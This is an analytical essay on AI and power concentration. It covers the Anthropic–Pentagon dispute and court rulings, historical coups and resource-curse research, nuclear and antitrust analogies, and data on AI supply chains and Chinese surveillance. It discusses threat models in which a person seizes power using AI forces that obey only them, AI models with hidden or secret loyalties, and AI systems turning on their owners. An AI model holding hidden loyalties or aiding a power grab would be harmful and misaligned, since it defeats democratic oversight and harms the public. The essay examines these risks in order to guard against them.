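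In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on killing without human control and on surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. A law-following AI wouldn't have settled this disagreement, because Anthropic wanted to rule out some uses that might be legal.

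On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

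| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might sabotage the system | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September 2026) |

In California the government argued that it couldn't trust a company that had criticised it in the press and wanted an "operational veto". According to Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would need to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. He also warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it couldn't see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government then argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version.

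Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that Congress had written the statute for covert sabotage, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth hadn't properly considered milder measures, and that the required risk assessment had come from the wrong official, Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the security argument was a pretext and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon can still buy its AI from other companies under her ruling.

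The case in Washington went the other way. In April the appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second designation. In its order, published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply-chain risk and when urgency justifies a shortened procedure. In September the majority upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

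The second statute's broader wording may explain part of the difference, since the government didn't have to call Anthropic an adversary. But the wording can't explain why the majority also found no violation of the Constitution. The judges in Washington deferred much more to the secretary's view of national security. That deference could affect other developers too, because every developer can alter its next model before delivery. If that ability is enough to justify a designation, the secretary can choose which company to exclude.

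Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October when it asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The second designation remains in force until the court acts.

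### Does a company's control over a model check the state?

Like an official who refuses an order, Anthropic declined to take part and gave its reasons. The government's best reply is that voters elected the president, not Anthropic's chief executive. If a company can forbid a lawful military operation, someone the public can't remove is making defence policy, and another company might use the same power to protect a foreign investor or favour a political party.

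The facts of the case weaken both positions. Anthropic had very little control in practice. It would have had to detect, challenge and stop a prohibited use to meet the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, but it couldn't see how the military used Claude. Its restrictions were promises in a contract. Hegseth also told the company that he had many other suppliers, so its refusal could delay the Pentagon but probably not prevent anything. A company's refusal is a strong check only if every other capable supplier also refuses or the government depends on that company, and a company the government depends on would be powerful enough to need a check of its own.

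A company that openly refuses a particular government use of its AI deserves legal protection, even if it is wrong about that use. If it states its limits before signing a contract, the government can go to another supplier, and Congress and the public can judge the dispute. Secretly building a restriction, or loyalty to the company, into the model doesn't deserve the same protection, because it would deny them those choices.

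Limits set by public institutions would be better still. Congress could ban the two uses, and courts can adapt older rights. In 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against police powers in Hesse and Hamburg to run automated analyses of large databases. It held that combining data the police already hold can be a new intrusion on people's rights and needs its own justification. The court's reasoning is close to Anthropic's argument about surveillance, but the court's decisions bind the government.

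### Contract terms

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI service contracts. The clause keeps private companies out of military decisions. Its main weakness is that the Pentagon's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret. Restrictions written by the supplier can fill gaps in the law, but they are hard to enforce when the supplier can't see how the customer uses its AI. A contract could give an independent inspector access to the usage records. Even then, people surveilled in breach of the contract generally couldn't sue, because they aren't parties to it.

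O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that Congress fund an agency's AI agents only if the agency first proves, by a specified test, that they follow the law. All suppliers would face the same rule, so none could win a contract by offering a more obedient model. The proposal's weakness is enforcement, because the executive would run or commission the tests, often on classified systems, and Congress might not learn of a violation until the agents had been in use for years.

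### Emergency powers

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows how a government might override contract terms. The act lets the president require companies to prioritise defence orders, but no court has decided whether the president could use it to force a developer to remove safety restrictions or retrain a model. The president's power has limits even in wartime, as in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure.

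Congress has authorised a great deal since then. A president can declare a national emergency alone, which gives access to powers in many statutes, and can veto an attempt by Congress to end it. A bill first introduced in 2019, the ARTICLE ONE Act, would make emergencies expire after 30 days unless Congress approved them. Its main weakness here is that a president with automated security forces could do a lot in 30 days, including putting pressure on the legislators who were about to vote. In Germany, a state of defence normally can't begin until parliament declares it by a two-thirds majority, and the constitution protects the Constitutional Court's work while it lasts. This requirement could delay the response to a real attack, so the constitution makes exceptions for when parliament can't meet, and a government might abuse those exceptions.

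### Whistleblower protection

Courts and legislatures can't stop an abuse they don't know about. American law protects employees of defence contractors who report illegal conduct connected with a contract, but disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities fall under separate rules. California's frontier AI law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which it defines mainly by deaths, large financial damage and loss of control. An engineer who found that a model secretly favoured one official might therefore not qualify. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would cover AI company staff nationwide. The EU protects people who report breaches of many of its laws, but leaves national security to the member states.

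Broader definitions would help, but these laws all depend on a person who knows what is happening. If AI agents did most of the work in a ministry, perhaps only a few people would see an illegal instruction, and they might be the ones who gave it. Agents could report such instructions to an inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct within an agency. But the agents would raise false alarms, and whoever controlled them might turn off the reporting. Inspectors general are also vulnerable to dismissal. President Trump fired more than a dozen in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the firings unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

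## Historical and comparative cases

Soldiers and officials may have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, but the law can't guarantee that they will. Political scientists study past coups to find out when people refuse. They also study governments that don't rely on taxes for revenue, and earlier attempts to control dangerous technologies and dominant companies. Nobody in these cases could replace a whole workforce with machines, so the cases are a guide to AI only where the same mechanism would still operate.

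### How a case can test a theory

Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea to show that resource income alone doesn't determine how a ruler treats the population. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Each received a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Yet between 1971 and 2010, deaths among infants and young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, and only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

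Two countries always differ in many ways, so researchers also trace the steps between the supposed cause and the result. Eibl and Hertog think that autocrats with oil spend the revenue on welfare when they fear a revolt. If this is right, Oman's spending on schools and clinics should have followed a threat. It did, since Sultan Qaboos faced a rebellion in the south when he took power in 1970.

Researchers also look for hard cases, in which a theory ought to fail. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Rabinowitz describes the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 as a hard case for the theory that coups depend on what soldiers expect of one another. The most senior officers all supported the coup, so their combined strength should have been enough for it to succeed, but it collapsed within days.

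The choice of cases can also mislead. Someone who studied only successful coups might notice that the plotters usually seized a radio station, without learning that many failed plotters did the same.

### Coups and what soldiers expect of one another

According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000. For *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh compiled data on 471 attempts from those years and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants to learn why some attempts succeed.

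Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took in a coup. They joined the side they expected to win, because backing the loser would endanger them and their soldiers. Game theorists call this a coordination game: each person wants to do what the others are doing and has to guess what that will be. An unpopular plot can therefore succeed if officers expect one another to support it. For this reason, Singh rejects the older view that a coup is like an election among officers, which the more popular side wins. Singh also rejects the view that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, because neither side usually wants a civil war.

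Coup plotters head for the broadcasting station because everyone who hears a broadcast knows that everyone else has heard it too, as Singh explains in an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019). In Moscow in 1991, Boris Yeltsin's supporters won the contest over expectations by spreading word that troops were deserting the plotters. The plotters became so unsure of their own soldiers that they called off the attack on parliament.

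*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) puts this reasoning into a formal model. A participant gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails. The government's strength, θ, is the share of potential participants who must join to bring it down, and each person can estimate θ only roughly. When those estimates are nearly accurate, the government in the model falls if θ is below b/(b + k). If b and k are equal, this threshold is one half, so a coup that needs 40% of potential participants succeeds and one that needs 60% fails, although the second would also succeed if everyone joined.

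Coup attempts have become rarer, but the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable, at about half. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) argues that this is because plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects their calculation more than the strength of governments. With the same b and k, plotters need a chance of success of at least k/(b + k), which is a half when the two are equal. If AI made failure less dangerous for plotters, so that k was only a third of b, they would act at a 25% chance. A falling success rate would then not be reassuring, because it could come with many more attempts.

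Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that his data start in 1950, which leaves out the coup attempts in Japan in 1936 and Germany in 1944. The rebels in Tokyo lost their allies once the emperor ordered the army to put them down. In the plot against Hitler, both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers wouldn't turn against him while he lived, and even the plot's supporters began to desert it after the radio announced that he had survived. Orbach concludes that ideology and civilians matter more than Singh allows. Both cases still fit a looser version of Singh's theory, since ideology shaped what officers expected of one another.

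Turkey's failed coup of 2016 is harder to explain by expectations alone. The plotters seized a television station and announced that they had won, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Rabinowitz adds a 1967 case from Ghana, where the plotters controlled the messages until loyal officers arrested them. Expectations clearly matter, but soldiers sometimes stay loyal regardless of who they expect to win.

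### What automated forces would change

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines built to obey one person would act whether or not anyone else did, so a plotter who controlled enough of them wouldn't have to persuade anybody.

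The plotter wouldn't need a fully automated army. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when other units didn't intervene. Suppose one person controls machines that make up 40% of the forces, and b and k are equal in the model above. The coup could then bring down a government that falls only when 70% of the forces join, because the plotter has 40% and can count on up to half of the remaining 60%. Without the machines, the limit would be 50%. Officers might also come to rely on a single AI system for strategic advice, and whoever controlled it could convince all of them at once that the coup had already won.

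Most of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose would restore the need for cooperation. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and orders should pass through several officials. Armed forces should buy from several independent developers, so that one company's hidden loyalties can't spread through all of them. In the example, a rule that kept anyone from controlling more than 10% of the forces would lower the limit from 70% to 55%. Developers should train their systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and should audit the systems' alignment with access to the training data. They also need security that their senior executives can't get around, and should give outsiders such as auditors and legislators access to the same capabilities the executives have.

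Davidson and colleagues concede that a leader who wanted power could remove many of these safeguards, but they point out that some, such as the terms of a supplier's contract, need someone else's consent to change. They also think many people would seize power only if they happened to be in a position to, so even modest obstacles would help. That seems plausible for an ambitious company executive but less so for a head of state already at odds with the courts. Divided command can also slow the military response to a real attack.

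Singh's finding still applies to a partly automated army as long as people maintain the machines, supply them or can switch them off. Speed is a bigger difference, because an automated force could complete a coup before most people knew it had started. The Moscow coup lasted days, long enough for the plotters to lose their nerve and for the officers around them to change sides.

### States that don't need their taxpayers

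A government may stop depending on its people for money, and political scientists have studied this in oil states. According to the theory of the political "resource curse", a ruler who sells oil can keep taxes low, pay for patronage and ignore the population, which makes the country less likely to become a democracy.

The main challenge to the resource curse theory came from Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They followed each country over time, using data that went back as far as 1800, because countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways unrelated to oil. They found no curse overall, and judged that only eight of the 53 countries that relied on resources might have suffered one.

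In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Oil income held back democracy only after governments took over the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with larger oil incomes as producers.

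Andersen and Ross also object to the count of 53. Most of those countries became more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy in the same years. Counting only the oil countries is like judging a drug by how many patients improved on it, without comparing them to patients who didn't take it.

Schmoll and Swenson report in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still disagree about whether the resource curse exists, although there is substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. Much seems to depend on what a country was like before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti find in *Oil discoveries and democracy* that the effect varies from country to country, and Drago and Laine cite their work as showing that relatively democratic countries escaped the harm. Norway had a stable democracy and a competent,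 largely honest civil service when it struck oil, and its national fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Guyana started producing oil more recently and has weaker institutions, but Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil hasn't fundamentally changed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

### Testing the "intelligence curse"

Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace human labour would give every government and large company the incentives of an oil state, because their revenue would no longer depend on people's work. Parents might still want human teachers, but nobody would have a financial reason to fund the schools. They expect the effect to be stronger than the resource curse from oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to prepare for a different economy, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army.

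The evidence on oil supports part of this argument. It suggests that income that doesn't come from the population helps autocrats stay in power, so an autocracy that grew rich from AI would probably last longer. It gives much less reason to expect established democracies to fail. Norway is only a partial counterexample, because oil provides only about 30% of its public revenue. The government still needs most Norwegians to work and pay taxes, a need that Drago and Laine expect to end.

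Some researchers suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average developed country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. A large shift towards taxes on AI companies would be a warning. But Norway, a democracy, also gets far more than 11.5% of its revenue from oil, so revenue shares need to be considered alongside the condition of the courts, the press and elections.

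Ownership is the largest difference between the two curses. In Andersen and Ross's account, oil became politically damaging once governments controlled the income. Private companies own frontier AI, so the income might stay with them, as oil profits did before the 1970s. That wouldn't necessarily protect democracy. Those oil companies were mostly foreign to the countries where they drilled, whereas American AI companies can lobby and fund campaigns at home. Most other countries would be customers and could lose the wages they tax without gaining any AI revenue, a position no oil producer has been in.

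The rebellion in Oman suggests that even an autocrat with independent income may share that income if seriously threatened, much as in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can take back such concessions, and that a government with advanced AI could spot nearly every threat early.

### The Baruch Plan and nuclear inspection

Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison for a technology too dangerous to leave to national rivalry. In early 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, a committee of American officials and scientists proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. They didn't think inspectors could reliably police plants in national hands. If no country was allowed to have such a plant, finding one in national hands would be enough to prove a violation. Bernard Baruch, who presented the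 plan to the United Nations that June, added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected both the inspections and the loss of its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

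Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, draw lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan and other efforts to control nuclear weapons between 1944 and 1951. They find that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that the support may be fragile or cynical. Secrecy made informed debate harder, and scientists had influence only when they understood politics. The dispute over who should disarm first would return if a country leading in AI offered to share control only after its rivals had stopped. The Baruch Plan would also have given one authority a monopoly on the world's most dangerous technology, and that authority would itself have needed oversight.

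Governments later settled for a weaker arrangement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970. Under the treaty, most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Inspectors can measure this material, and the agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb and tries to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month.

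The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections have a mixed record. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and then opened its records, and the agency confirmed its account. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency obtained wider rights to visit undeclared sites in countries that agreed to them. In North Korea, inspectors' samples contradicted the government's account of its plutonium in 1992, but nobody could make it comply, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

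Compute is the closest equivalent to plutonium in AI. A data centre with 100,000 chips that each draw a kilowatt needs 100 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide. But a trained model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, so no inspector could confirm that a developer had deleted every copy. A company could also switch its chips from permitted work to forbidden training within hours, too quickly for monthly checks to catch. The nuclear treaty binds governments, which mostly ran the weapons programmes themselves, whereas governments that signed an AI treaty would first have to control their own companies.

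### Railways and trusts in the Gilded Age

The United States has controlled powerful companies before. In the late nineteenth century, railways had such large economies of scale that many towns had only one line. Standard Oil refined about 90% of the country's oil by 1880. Its size helped it get secret railway discounts that its competitors didn't get.

The public response took decades. Congress created a commission to regulate railways in 1887 and passed the Sherman Act in 1890, but the Supreme Court soon weakened both. In 1895 it let a company keep control of nearly all American sugar refining, reasoning that manufacturing wasn't commerce, and in 1897 it ruled that the commission couldn't set rates. Congress gave the commission that power in 1906 and banned corporate donations to federal campaigns in 1907. The Court did not uphold the break-up of Standard Oil until 1911, and by then new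 competitors had cut the company's market share to about two-thirds.

This history gives grounds for optimism, because elected governments restrained companies with enormous political influence. They did so partly by limiting money in politics, which is where Zingales's circle could be broken. But regulation could also serve the industry. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who later became attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the commission, because it could satisfy the public's demand for supervision while doing the railways little harm.

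AI also has economies of scale, and access to chips and cloud computing matters now as access to railways did then. The thirty-year delay would be much more dangerous if a company could build a lasting lead in two or three years. An AI company would be easier to break up in one way, because each successor company could receive a copy of the whole model, whereas only one could own a particular refinery, but chips and staff would still have to be divided.

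The railways also needed their workers. When wage cuts set off a national strike in 1877, the militia in Pittsburgh sympathised with the strikers and did little to clear the tracks. The authorities brought in troops from Philadelphia, who killed about twenty people, and the crowd then burned the railway's property. The strike failed, but it showed how much the companies and the state depended on workers and militiamen who might refuse to cooperate.

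### The limits of analogy

In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) studied how American leaders used history when they decided in 1965 to send large numbers of troops to Vietnam. They tended to choose past cases for superficial similarities and held on to them even when someone pointed out the differences. George Ball, a senior diplomat, warned that the Korean War was a poor guide because in Korea the United States had had a UN mandate and a stable local government, but President Johnson escalated anyway.

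Analogies for AI carry the same danger, because each suggests its own remedy. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons tend to want one authority in control, while those who compare it to railways tend to want several competitors with equal access, and both can't be right about the same system. It is safer to ask whether a particular mechanism, such as an officer's fear of joining the losing side, would still work. This can fail too, since the link between oil and democracy changed within about a decade although the oil itself stayed the same.

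The most important factor in extreme power concentration is a workforce that its owner can replace completely, and no historical case has one. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret, employed 130,000 people at its peak, as 80,000 Hours notes. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar accepted that the predicted concentration would be "way more extreme than anything we've seen in the past", but expects it anyway because AI could make human labour worthless.

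Some rulers have reduced their dependence on their own citizens by hiring outsiders. About nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, who do most of the work, while citizens live well but have little say in government. Bahrain recruited many of its police abroad, and they helped to put down mass protests in 2011. But these outsiders were still people, who could go home, bargain or turn on their employers. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought slave soldiers, the Mamluks, expecting them to be more loyal than local troops, but in 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and took power. AI systems might also turn on their owner, but that would be a failure of alignment, and the history of armies offers no way to estimate how likely it is.

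## Data on markets, lobbying and state use of AI

There is no historical case of a fully replaceable workforce, but researchers can measure who controls AI now, how governments use it and what its developers spend on politics. Most of this work uses public records, so it covers contracts, sales and declared spending much better than it covers secret activity.

### How concentrated each layer of the supply chain is

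The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. If four companies hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is 3.3 in the four-company example. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

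*Artificial Intelligence* applies the index to the whole AI supply chain, from the models that people use down to the metals in the chips.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
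| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

*Values as of July 2026. The figures for minerals treat each country as a single supplier.*

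AI chips themselves have no index in the paper, but one company supplies about 86% of them. That share alone would contribute 7,396 points.

The broad pattern is convincing, but the score for models is the least reliable number in the table. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between models. People who use ChatGPT through its own app don't appear in the data, so the market for AI assistants could be much more concentrated. A count of who released frontier models in 2025 gives an even lower score, about 490, but it gives a model with a thousand users the same weight as one with a billion.

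Concentration also doesn't rise at every step up the supply chain. Copper mining scores 1,206, less than cloud computing. The mineral scores assume that a country's producers act together, which is reasonable when the state controls exports. China, for example, began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States the following year.

A high concentration score doesn't by itself show that a supplier can charge what it likes, because new suppliers may be able to enter the market. For many minerals they could, given time. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the metal, so its position depends on refineries that other countries could also build. Until they do, losing the supply is a greater danger to buyers than higher prices. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise would add only 0.9% to that cost, but the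 manufacturer couldn't make the chip without gallium.

The results also depend on whether one counts companies or countries. The concentration score for frontier models, grouped by their developers' nationality, was about 2,977 in 2023 and 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, although the later figure is based on only 23 models. The distinction matters because competition law can address a dominant cloud company but can't break up a foreign state's refineries.

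### Who owns the compute

Cloud market shares measure sales, so they leave out the chips a company keeps for its own models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measures ownership instead, using public information on 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019. Companies owned about 40% of the computing performance in the data in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities shrank. The United States had about 75% of the total and China about 15%, which would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) by country of at least 5,850.

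Pilz and colleagues estimated that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Secret clusters, especially in China, could change the split between countries, but they would have to be enormous to reverse the shift towards company ownership. Owners also don't always use their machines themselves. They may rent them to an AI developer, though they can still refuse to renew the contract.

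The shift affects oversight as well as competition. Marciniak points out that researchers without large amounts of compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its models. New owners will also find it hard to catch up quickly with companies that already have electricity for their data centres, even if they have the money. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection.

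### Whether open-weight models narrow the gap

Open-weight models have reduced the leaders' advantage in quality. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the best closed model's lead over the best open one fell from 8.0% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The report used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average across many tests. In late 2026 the best of them are still some months behind.

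Many developers also use Chinese open-weight models, which accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. However, OpenRouter probably attracts customers who are unusually willing to switch between models.

If open-weight models lag the best closed models by only a few months, it is harder for a company to charge monopoly prices for long. The short lag is less reassuring about a seizure of power, because these comparisons cover only released models and a company can use a stronger one internally, and because releasing weights for free does not redistribute compute.

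### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most detailed evidence on whether AI strengthens a government comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether autocrats benefit from AI and whether AI companies benefit from autocrats. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies had bought from facial-recognition companies.

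Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest. An increase of about 18 unrest events in a quarter (one standard deviation) was followed by roughly 0.7 additional contracts in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations). Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it.

Some other change, such as a local economic slump, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as a source of chance variation. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people also gather in a particular city, but it has no obvious connection with the police budget. They used an algorithm to select the most useful predictors from 18 weather measurements and their combinations. Unrest predicted in this way was also followed by more purchases, and the estimated effect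 was nearly twice as large, at 0.38. However, that estimate is sensitive to how the method randomly divides the data, and the median across 100 different divisions was 0.24.

The researchers then tested whether the technology worked by checking whether weather that usually brings unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more facial recognition. A simple comparison of places would have been misleading, because those that bought the most AI also had the most unrest. One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and by more than half when the police had also bought more cameras.

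The main estimate for facial recognition alone just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, though it passes when the analysis adjusts for population. A more basic weakness is that, although the weather varied by chance, police purchases of AI did not, so the forces that bought it may have become more effective for other reasons. To check this, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, and found no clear effect on unrest. Adjusting for police hiring hardly changed the main result. These checks make a causal effect plausible, but they can't rule out every other change in policing.

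Police hiring data bear directly on whether rulers will need fewer people. A year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring fewer officers, and more of its recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The software took over some of the surveillance, but officers still had to make the arrests.

The companies gained as well. Two years after winning its first security contract from an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of them were for commercial customers. Companies with these contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Access to police data may explain part of this, because companies can use video from street cameras to train products for other buyers.

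Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and innovation can reinforce each other, but they don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. The contracts they study date from 2013 to 2019 and cover facial recognition systems. They don't estimate what would happen if AI also gave the orders or carried out the arrests.

### Exports of surveillance technology

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) followed up with *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, which covers 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, but it made only 250 of the sales, or about 15%. The United States made 215.

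China and the United States differed more in who bought their surveillance AI than in their export totals. Compared with China's exports of other advanced technology, such as robots, its surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest, but mature democracies did not, and there was no similar increase for other technologies.

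Mature democracies still bought more systems on average, about 18 each from all suppliers, compared with between eight and nine for each autocracy or weak democracy. We can therefore infer little from the technology itself about how a government will use it, since a police force can use the same software to search for a missing child or a protest organiser.

The data come mostly from company announcements, and American companies may be less willing to publicise sales to dictators. The main comparisons held when the researchers left out the United States. But they knew the price of only about 5% of the deals, so they mostly recorded whether countries traded at all. Purchases from China during unrest also coincided with a decline in the quality of elections, but this doesn't prove that the equipment caused it, because a government that is already dismantling democracy might buy surveillance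 equipment.

### Newer tests and the trouble with counting protests

Later research suggests that cameras, recognition software and people play different roles in controlling protest. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, used 8.2 million street photographs to map cameras in China and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total. *AI-tocracy* also found that cameras alone didn't suppress unrest. In the newer study, cameras did reduce protest within about 200 metres of the most heavily watched places, though some protests may have moved a few streets away. The newer study covers far more events, but its result for facial recognition is a correlation.

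Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes* reports a statistical analysis which finds that complaints in China are less likely to grow into unrest where there are more surveillance agents, local workers who visit residents and try to settle disputes. The analysis finds no such effect for more cameras. Agents lose one point in their performance reviews for failing to keep patrol records, and two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action.

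In *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026), Han Zhang argues that information doesn't stop a protest unless local police or other agents act on it, and that governments used to have little ability to check whether they did. If AI let superiors watch the agents as closely as the agents watch residents, a ruler would still need the agents' labour but would depend less on their loyalty.

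Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, doubt that AI has given China's government decisive control. They point to the nationwide protests against Covid-19 lockdowns in 2022 and to continuing disputes over wages and land. They think AI may matter more in countries that never had China's network of local informants and officials, because their governments can now buy much of a surveillance system ready-made. Persistent protest doesn't refute *AI-tocracy*, because surveillance could, for example, prevent a quarter of protests while falling wages caused even more new ones.

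Protest counts are also least reliable where a government controls information. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 events from April to June 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier. Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, thinks heavier censorship explains much of the fall, which might otherwise look like a success for surveillance. An earlier issue found that two-thirds of 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had disappeared.

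Beraja and colleagues argue that China's censors generally didn't target news of the local unrest covered in the study, and they report similar results for more and less sensitive events. But they relied on an automated news database, and Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues warn in *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* that the database's size can make it seem more credible than it is.

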